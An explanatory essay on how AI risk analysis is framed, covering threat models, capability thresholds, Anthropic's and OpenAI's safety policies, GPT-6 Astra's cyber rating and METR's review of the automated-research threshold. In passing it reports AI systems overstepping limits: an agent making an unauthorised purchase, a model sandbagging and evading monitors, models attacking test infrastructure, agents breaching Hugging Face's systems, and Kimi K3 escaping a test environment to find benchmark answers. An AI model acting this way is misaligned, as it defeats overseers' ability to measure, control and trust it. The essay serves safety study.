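# Whether AI Risk Analysis Should Start from Capabilities, Deployment Roles or General Intelligence Thresholds

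## What an AI threat model is and why its starting point matters

AI risk analysis is the work of finding out how AI systems could cause harm, how likely and severe that harm would be, and what would reduce it. AI companies do it before they release a model, governments do it when they write rules, and organisations that buy AI products do it, or should, before they hand over a task. The basic unit of this work is the threat model, an account of how a particular harm could come about, from its source through each step to the damage. The term comes from computer security. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warn that this origin may narrow attention to security risks, and they prefer "risk model". Many harms involve no attacker, such as those that occur when a system breaks at a bad moment.

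Rohin Shah, then a new researcher on DeepMind's safety team, divided threat models into two parts in the February 2021 talk *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*. The development model explains how the AI comes about, and the risk model explains how that AI leads to harm. Shah was concerned with existential catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the slides define only as a "powerful AI system" and leave "deliberately vague". But Shah insisted that both parts use the same notion of AGI. Otherwise the development model might explain how we get an AI that writes well while the risk model depends on one that plans far ahead, and the threat model would not explain how the AI that gets built leads to harm.

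The slides give examples of threat models with one half missing. In one familiar story, a utility maximiser, a system that picks whatever plan scores highest on a fixed goal, gathers power and resources as a result. The story suggests remedies, such as milder optimisation, but doesn't explain how anyone would come to build such a system, so nobody can say how likely it is. Stories that begin from language models describe a plausible route to AGI but no path to harm, so they leave researchers with nothing to fix. Shah's own candidate has both a route to AGI and a path to harm. Neural networks trained on diverse tasks develop general skills. Then the world changes, in a pandemic for instance, and the system adapts and goes on having large effects but no longer does what people want. Even so, Shah thought the field had no compelling examples yet. *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup*, the announcement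 of the talk, explains that a good threat model would let a researcher judge a piece of work by how much less likely it makes the story.

The division also works for harms smaller than extinction. For a faulty hospital system, the development half covers who built it, who bought it and who connected it to what, and the risk half covers what happens to patients. Whatever the scale of the harm, every step needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make this point about extinction scenarios in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, where they note that people often treat proof that AI could cause serious disruption as proof of the whole path to extinction.

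Analysts commonly sort threat models by cause. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The blog essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) divides them into misuse, misalignment with loss of control (people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a system), and concentration of power. *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Ngo, 2024) proposes dropping the distinction between misuse, where humans use AI to do bad things, and misalignment, where the AI itself acts against human intentions. Ngo argues that once AI systems act on their own, a person misusing one will just give it a task and let it act, so the two cases will look much alike and call for much the same monitoring. Ngo's replacement is the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power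 illegitimately, regardless of which members are in charge. This category fits power grabs well but is less useful for the hospital system, where nobody is trying to grab power.

### The vocabulary, in one example

Whatever the causes are, the analyst has to decide what to examine first. Suppose a forty-person company connects an AI assistant to its email.

The assistant's **capability** is what it can do when it has good prompts, tools and resources. It may be able to write a convincing fake invoice, even if nobody at the company ever asks for one. Its **propensity** is what it tends to do in ordinary use, which can differ from what its makers intended. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator bought something for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to seek consent before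 a purchase. An email assistant with a similar tendency would send a reply when its user wanted only a draft.

An **affordance** is a resource or channel through which a system can affect the world. Here it is the connection to the mail server, without which the assistant cannot send what it writes. A **permission** is an authorisation to use an affordance in a given way. The company might let the assistant read and draft emails but require a person to press "send". Stix and colleagues give the similar example of a system that can read posts on a social media site but is not allowed to publish there. Permission to publish would also be useless if the system could not reach the site.

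The assistant's **role** is the job it has in this setting and the affordances and permissions that go with it. Sorting customer enquiries is one role and approving supplier payments from the same mailbox is another, even if the same model does both. An analyst can therefore infer very little from the name of the setting alone. Stix and colleagues contrast a military system that transliterates archive documents with one in active use for targeting.

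**Dependence** is how much people or organisations would lose if the system failed or were withdrawn, given how long they would need to replace it. If the assistant disappeared in its first week, the company could lose an afternoon's work. Two years later, with the office manager gone and all orders coming in through the assistant, the company might lose contracts in a week's outage, even if the model had not changed. One respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, said that JPMorgan would be extremely vulnerable if its fraud detection went down.

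### Three places to start

The first option is to ask what the system can do. The evidence then comes mostly from tests, such as tests of whether it finds flaws in software or gives useful help to someone who wants to make a weapon.

Another starting point is to ask what tasks the system has been given and who relies on it. The analyst needs access lists, contracts and staffing plans to answer this, and could do much of the analysis without testing the model.

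The analyst can instead ask whether AI has reached a general level at which the risks change. That level is usually AGI, commonly understood as AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at virtually all of them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives a very pure example, in which the hazard is an AI with superintelligent capabilities, the event is that it makes bioweapons and builds drones, and the consequence is human extinction. The countermeasures in that model mostly come early in this chain, chiefly halting development in time. A grid operator's safety engineer, starting from the AI's role, would more naturally think of backup controls and a manual override.

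### The first question as a filter

Two invented cases show how much the choice of starting point can matter. In the first, an electricity company installs a small model that forecasts demand and switches power lines accordingly. The model cannot write malicious code or explain how to culture a pathogen, and it would be very bad at most office work. In the second, a laboratory finishes training a model that is extremely good at breaking into computer systems but well below human level in many other fields. The model is kept on a locked server and has no users.

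| Case | Screen for dangerous capabilities | Screen for role and dependence | Screen for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model running a power grid | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Strong model that nobody has deployed | Fails | Passes | Passes |

Passing means only that the screen raises no alarm. The grid model fails on its role because many people need the electricity. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how local disturbances in a grid run by many AI agents could grow into large blackouts that paralyse hospitals, transport and communications. The agents' opacity would make the fault harder to find and the outage longer. This scenario involves many interacting agents, so it applies only partly to a single small model, but the grid is tightly coupled in both cases. A comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that catastrophe remains possible if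 fragile AI components underpin critical infrastructure without fallback mechanisms. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise hold that a system can create a hard control problem without surpassing humans in every domain, if people connect it to consequential decisions.

The strong model fails the capability screen because it may not stay isolated. A thief could copy it, or the laboratory could release it next month, and others would then have its ability before anyone had prepared. An analyst who looks only at roles has nothing to examine until that happens. An analyst waiting for AGI would let both cases through.

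Nobody can examine every system in depth, so analysts need filters, and sometimes one is enough. Bengio and colleagues name three factors that would allow loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system the access and opportunity to do harm. If a harm requires all three, solid proof that one is absent rules it out, so the analysis can stop at a capability screen that provides such proof. But the grid failure requires no dangerous capability, and the model's weakness may well be the cause, so finding no hacking skill in a test gives no reassurance about that risk.

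Even where the logic holds, the model's deployment role affects how strong the proof must be. Google DeepMind produced a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) based on the claim that its model was unable to scheme, that is, to pursue aims hidden from its overseers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the company did not analyse how critical the deployment was, and argues that a safety case should be as rigorous as that criticality requires. It judges the criticality to be high even if the model were used only inside Google DeepMind, because the company builds frontier AI with effects across the world. The objection does not show that the model could scheme, but it does mean that the safety case set no standard of proof for the claim that it couldn't.

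### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Screens of this kind usually include a threshold, a level above which someone must take further action. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three types of threshold by what they measure.

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers can easily measure the amount of computation and forecast it before training starts. But it is a very rough guide to danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

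A capability threshold is a stated level of one dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards, such as filters, monitoring or limits on access. It is a more direct measure of potential harm than computation is, but it leaves out how many people would want to misuse the model, whether they could access it, and how well prepared society is. It also differs from a general intelligence threshold such as AGI, which concerns broad ability, so a model can cross one without coming near the other.

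A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm itself. Older industries have such limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear industry treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. The term is not always used this way. OpenAI's 2023 framework called its limits "risk thresholds" but defined them by what a model could do.

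Koessler and colleagues treat computation as a proxy for capabilities and capabilities as a proxy for risk. Each step from computation to risk is harder to measure but more relevant. They advise companies to define risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

To illustrate the middle step with made-up numbers, suppose a regulator will accept a model that raises the yearly chance of a certain attack by at most 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a competent group attempting the attack with the model in a given year is 1 in 100. The model may then raise that group's chance of success by at most one percentage point, because 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The capability threshold belongs at the level where, based on tests and expert judgment, the model would give that much help. If the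 company vets its users and cuts the chance of an attempt to 1 in 1,000, the same model may raise the group's chance of success by up to ten percentage points.

Koessler and colleagues (2024) found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that harm was, which can make thresholds stricter than necessary. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) still describe the thresholds in use as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. They write that a phrase like "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon identifies a legitimate concern but is too vague to enforce consistently. They regard capabilities as sources of risk, not risks in themselves, and think that testing them in isolation can lead to underestimates as well as overestimates. The main obstacle to doing better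 is a lack of evidence. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound the ways their machines fail, but nobody can yet do that for general-purpose AI working in open-ended settings.

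## How to analyse risk from dangerous capabilities

Capability analysis works backwards from a severe harm. The analyst asks which abilities people need to cause that harm but currently lack, then tests whether a model would supply them. The capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies come from this kind of analysis.

### From a research proposal to company policies

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues proposed that developers test general-purpose models for dangerous abilities, as they already did for bias and truthfulness. The group included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They used "extreme" to mean harms such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or disruption of the political order on a similar scale. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception,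 persuasion, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation. Self-proliferation is a model's ability to break out of its environment and acquire the money and computers to keep operating.

Many rules proposed at the time, such as the draft EU AI Act with its list of high-risk applications, classified AI by its use. Shevlane and colleagues argued that a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities could cause harm even in a setting that looked low-risk, so someone had to examine the model as well as the setting. They also wanted tests of propensity, but their rule of thumb began with capability. Under it, developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves. They deliberately left out harms that depend mainly on social and economic forces, and harms from models that do important jobs badly,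 such as a weak model that runs a power grid.

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its if-then commitments required Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of ability in, for example, biology. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, according to Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026).

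All three frameworks have since changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026 and has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI that automates research, and one depends on how far people rely on a system and what it can access. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its models' capabilities, the relevant threat models, its safeguards and the risk that remains.

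OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for a model it released in September 2026, explains the biological levels. A model is High if it can give beginners meaningful help with known severe threats, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the whole engineering cycle without people. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but it still used these levels for Astra in September. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also ties safeguards to thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels.

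### The procedure

The analyst starts with a harm specific enough to trace from beginning to end. "Cyberattack" is too broad, because it could mean anything from a stolen password to a national blackout. For Astra, OpenAI chose three scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system with multibillion-dollar consequences.

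The analyst then looks for the bottleneck, the ability whose scarcity now prevents the harm. A model changes little if it supplies an ability that the attacker already has or could easily hire. Shevlane and colleagues left generally useful abilities such as web browsing off their list, although an attacker might well need them. The bottleneck also depends on who the attacker is. OpenAI hypothesises that beginners mainly lack practical laboratory skill, especially the unwritten knowledge gained through experience, while experts who want something new will have more difficulty with ideas and design. If this hypothesis is wrong, even excellent tests based on it will measure the wrong ability.

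The next step is to set the capability threshold. Company policies usually define it by what a model could help someone do, which no single test measures. OpenAI therefore also sets "indicative thresholds", which are scores on particular tests. On several of its biology tests, the indicative threshold is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

Testers then try hard to make the model succeed, which researchers call elicitation. A model that refuses to answer may still know the answer, and a determined attacker may find a way round the refusal. Testers give the model tools, vary their prompts, and sometimes use a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse. On OpenAI's 60-question test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% when refusals counted as failures and 90% when they counted as successes. It passed the indicative threshold of 80% only under the second method,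 which OpenAI used. OpenAI still treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since longer runs or further training might bring out more. Elicitation can also fail because a model underperforms on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this and hide it, its monitors mostly failed to detect it.

A score means little until the analyst compares it with what people can do without the model. The simplest comparison is with experts who take the same test. On a set of 322 virology questions, 36 experts averaged 22%, while Astra scored 56%. This result shows that the model is good at answering such questions, but not how much it would help a beginner. To measure that, researchers give the same practical task to people with and without the model and compare their performance. They call the difference uplift.

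Finally, the developer matches safeguards to the path the harm would take. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its protections against theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) need not withstand sophisticated insiders. In its threat model for biological weapons, the danger came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets round a model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to give them that access, and the few employees who might be able to steal the model made little difference to the risk. Insiders would have been a much bigger concern under a different threat model, such as one in which a single state wants the weights.

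Risk analysis continues after release. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers to test a model again after further training or when they give it new tools, because either can add abilities that the earlier tests could not have found.

### Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. Both concern catastrophic harm, but they are based on very different kinds of attackers.

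| | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | An individual or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| What the attacker lacks | Competence that trained people have | One of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds in all |
| What the model must add | Significant help with obtaining and using a weapon | A working substitute for the specialist throughout the project |
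| Whom safeguards must stop | Individual users and relatively small teams | Well-funded and well-staffed groups too |

A model could easily cross the threshold for known weapons without reaching the one for novel weapons. A model that can patiently teach the standard literature could greatly help a beginner but be almost useless to a team of PhDs, who already know it. To help that team, the model would have to replace someone the team could not recruit. Anthropic also sets a higher bar for harm from novel weapons, at events comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

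For novel weapons, Anthropic also specifies the baseline, which is what the team could do in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed date matters because each new model may add only a little to the one before. A developer that always compared its new model with last year's could pass the threshold in small steps, none of which looked alarming.

For known weapons, Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers (separate programs that screen what goes into and comes out of the model), exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who find weaknesses, and security controls. It expects these to meet its own recommendation for the industry. For novel weapons, it recommends security roughly at the fourth level of a scale from the research organisation RAND, so that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal and misuse a model. Anthropic's own plan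 is more modest. It will extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats early. It does not say that it expects to meet the recommended standard by itself.

Finding out whether a model has crossed the threshold for known weapons proved harder than Anthropic had expected. Quick tests of biological knowledge were useful while models failed them, because a model that cannot answer basic questions about laboratory work is unlikely to help a beginner much. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly. The company could no longer argue strongly from those tests that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Beginners lack more than knowledge, and a person with correct written answers may still fail in the laboratory.

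Laboratory trials address that gap directly. Anthropic supported an extensive one, but the results were still ambiguous. Trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If a trial finds that a model gives beginners dangerous help, a stronger successor probably will too. The delay is a bigger problem for reassuring results, because the successor may give dangerous help that the tested model could not.

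Anthropic called this situation a "zone of ambiguity" and applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI did much the same with Astra, treating it as High in biology after it exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of four tests for that level. OpenAI suspected that two of those tests had become too easy to be informative, and it accepted that laboratory trials might change its conclusion. Acting on precaution is sensible when the burden of safeguards is small compared with the possible harm, but it is less effective at persuading others. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to convince other companies and governments to act, but found that its own uncertainty made its case weak.

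### From lists of safeguards to a "strong argument"

ASL stands for AI Safety Level. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, each level had its own required safeguards. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it better understood more capable models. The term first applied to both models and safeguards. From October 2024 it covered only safeguards, and Anthropic defined capability thresholds separately. In March 2025 the company dropped its plan to define the tests for each level while its models were still one level below, because dangerous abilities did not emerge in clear groups.

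Version 3.0 no longer lists safeguards for future levels. Anthropic still uses the ASL labels for protections already in place, but it found a specific list for future abilities "overly rigid". The higher levels also seemed to require measures that no company could take alone. RAND describes its fifth security level, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have written easier requirements for ASL-4 and ASL-5, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

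Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" about what particular attackers could do, instead of working from a list. For known weapons, the argument must show that neither using the product nor stealing the model would make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer will probably need to show that attackers cannot easily and reliably jailbreak the model, but it can choose its evidence, including methods invented after Anthropic wrote the policy. A developer fails if people routinely get around its safeguards, even if it has installed all the expected ones.

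An outsider could check a list item by item, but the strength of an argument is a matter of judgement. Words such as "significantly" have the same weakness that Jackson and colleagues found in "meaningful uplift". Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly in what they consider good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. But its policy requires outside review only in some cases, mainly when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information.

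Anthropic also weakened its commitment. The old policy included a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and Anthropic had promised to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful will set the pace, so it recommends the strong argument to the whole industry but doesn't promise always to meet that standard itself. It makes firmer commitments only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. A company could make the argument more flexible without weakening its promise, or the reverse.

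OpenAI is also moving towards structured arguments. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes to require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. It describes full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cybersecurity threshold

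OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened (well-defended) critical systems without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra. On 1 September 2026, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach it.

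Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of those flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

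The most direct evidence came from expert-led trials on real software. Experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, then supervised it for safety without offering ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's access.

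The security company Irregular, an outside tester, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This makes it unclear whether Astra meets a definition that mentions "many" hardened systems, especially since the successes that OpenAI describes against such systems involve only one browser and one operating system. Still, a model that breaks into both in under two days each, without expert advice, could probably break into others. Tests show only the least that a model can do, so OpenAI had good reason to choose the higher rating.

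The rating led OpenAI to take precautions before any customer could use Astra. It delayed parts of the model's development, encrypted stored copies, and set up monitoring that alerts staff who can stop the model's work. It planned for two dangers, malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. To counter malicious users, it trained Astra to refuse more firmly. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

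To assess the risk from the model's own actions, OpenAI needed evidence of propensity. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and left open a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. A low rate does not lower a model's capability rating, but it is part of the assurance that Shevlane and colleagues asked for once a model is capable of extreme harm. It is also weaker evidence than a finding of capability, because a single successful attack proves that a model is capable of it, but no number of tests without an attack can prove that the model will never attempt one.

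### Moonshot's attempt to remove the ability

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, lets anyone download the weights of its models, so it cannot recall a copy or monitor people who run one on their own computers. Because many of OpenAI's safeguards would therefore be useless to it, Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. Before the October 2026 release, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without these cuts.

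The cuts removed only about a sixth of the gain over the earlier Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%. This is probably because much of the skill needed to exploit software is ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. On a test of coding agents, the released model came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Whether the reduction was worthwhile depends on what the model is compared with. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on the same test. Moonshot's model would have beaten that score without the reduction, but the released version did not, so Moonshot met its own standard. However, this standard loosens as competing models improve. If the next DeepSeek model scored 95%, Moonshot could release one that scored 94% and still claim not to have pushed the limits.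 Anthropic avoids this problem by always comparing against the AI of 2023.

### Reasons to start from capabilities

Developers usually have far more control over a model before release than after it, and open weights are an extreme case of this problem. Capability tests give developers results they can act on before release. OpenAI, for example, could strengthen Astra's isolation and monitoring while the model had no customers.

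A finding about capability also applies to every later use of the model. Developers cannot list every use of a general-purpose model in advance, and attackers will hide theirs. If good tests show that the model cannot supply an ability that attackers lack, the analyst can set that threat aside for every use, at least until someone retrains the model or gives it better tools. If the model can supply that ability, the developer needs safeguards even on a homework helper, because attackers can sign up for it too.

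Outsiders can also check claims about capabilities. Irregular tested Astra separately from OpenAI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of Moonshot's earlier model by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Few other kinds of evidence about a new model could be ready in those eleven days.

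Testing a model for dangerous capabilities can itself cause harm. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a badly run test of self-proliferation could let a model actually proliferate. In 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online. Testers don't know beforehand whether a model has a dangerous ability, so they have to contain it as though it does.

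## How to decide whether a capability threshold has been crossed

When OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, it could point to a working attack on a browser. Anthropic has a threshold that concerns the pace of AI research, so no single demonstration can settle whether it has been crossed. A company crosses it when its AI systems automate its researchers' work or speed it up dramatically, and other dangerous abilities could then arrive much sooner. In February 2026 Anthropic judged its best model "far from" automating such work, but in November it declared the threshold met. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the evidence several times in between, so outsiders can follow this decision more closely than most.

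### How the definition changed

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. The lower level was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one was a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. The comparison with a junior employee makes the lower level easy to picture, but either level could be reached without the other. A company could automate all its junior work and find that progress hardly changed because something else was limiting it, or it could speed up a great deal while people still did part of every job.

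Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and changed the threshold to AI that compresses two years of progress into one. It revised the wording again in April and July.

| Policy version | What counts as crossing |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 (lower level) | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI compresses two years of progress into one |
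| 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or automation helps to double the pace of progress and further acceleration seems likely |

Under version 3.4, "competitive cost" means within a factor of five of what the staff cost. The test for a doubled pace requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, since a company can speed up by hiring people or buying chips. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

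Anthropic added the July wording to settle the case where progress is steady only because help from AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere, such as a shortage of chips. AI would then be making research much faster than it otherwise would be, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because a steady trend gives little reason to expect a faster one. The company wants to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI, which then improves AI faster still. It admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

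Version 3.4 was apparently still in force in mid-November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found nothing on Anthropic's policy page dated later than its August Risk Report.

The burden of proof has shifted too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 let the company keep a model under its existing safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Version 3.4 treats the research threshold as met if Anthropic determines that it is. When the evidence is unclear, the older wording favours stricter safeguards, while the newer wording changes nothing until Anthropic makes that determination.

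### The arithmetic of doubling

In Anthropic's example of "double the rate of progress", a developer in a normal year trains with 3 times as much computation as the year before, and better algorithms get 3 times as much out of each unit of computation. Together these give a 9x "effective scaleup". Each year's growth multiplies the previous year's, so two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81x, and a developer moving at double the rate would achieve 81x in one year rather than 18x.

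If effective scale grows by a factor of *G* in a year, the developer has made log *G* / log 9 years of normal progress.

| Computation | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective scaleup | Years of normal progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3x | 9x | 1 |
| 3x | 9x | 27x | 1.5 |
| 6x | 6x | 36x | about 1.6 |
| 3x | 27x | 81x | 2 |

The last row is the most demanding. If AI speeds up research but doesn't increase the supply of chips, algorithms have to improve 27x in a year, which normally takes three years.

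This is also why doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. At best, researchers who got twice as much done would make two years of algorithmic progress in one, a 9x gain. With computation still growing 3x, the total gain would be 27x, or a year and a half of normal progress. The real figure would probably be lower, since researchers also have to wait for experiments to run, and good ideas get harder to find.

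Productivity gains are easy to overestimate. One point in the discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR is that if half of a researcher's time goes to things other than code, and the work needs both halves in fixed proportion, even instant coding can only double output. Staff may also misjudge their own gains. In a forum thread, wunan shared system card figures in which the median heavy user reported working twice as fast with AI, along with doubts that the true effect was so large. Even if those users were right, they were describing the speed of their own work, while the threshold concerns the pace of AI progress.

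### The February 2026 finding

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research "very low". Anthropic's most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could carry out long software tasks to a high standard. Its models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, meaning that they scored too high for the tests to distinguish a capable model from a dangerous one. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

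The most important question in Anthropic's survey of 16 people was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) mainly criticizes this question for its answer options. The most reassuring option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that option, and the survey would have been unanimous despite an estimated 40% chance of crossing the threshold within three months.

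Five people initially chose a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed these employees hard, but it had only summaries of the conversations. Because Anthropic followed up only on the alarming answers, any correction was likely to make the result look safer. Anthropic also told staff in the survey's title and introduction that their answers would help rule a higher safety level in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

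The survey was also about the wrong threshold, a deeper problem that a better questionnaire would not have solved. It was about replacing a junior employee, the threshold in the 2025 policy, but the policy in force when Anthropic published the report was about the pace of progress. METR pointed out that AI could carry out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. That would not be full automation, but progress could still become dramatically faster.

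METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that it had done so in any important field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. A reviewer can reasonably accept a developer's conclusion but reject the argument for it. Reporting the two judgements separately is useful because similar outside evidence may not be available for the next model.

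### From "not yet" to "met"

Outside testers had trouble with saturation too. In June METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on the model's mistakes in open-ended work and on a little extra information from Anthropic. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that such abilities were also getting harder to measure.

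Anthropic's August report rated the risk low, but with less conviction because models had saturated its best task-based tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Because the tests were no longer informative, the argument shifted to measures of how fast the company was working.

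The public and private versions of the report described that pace differently. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

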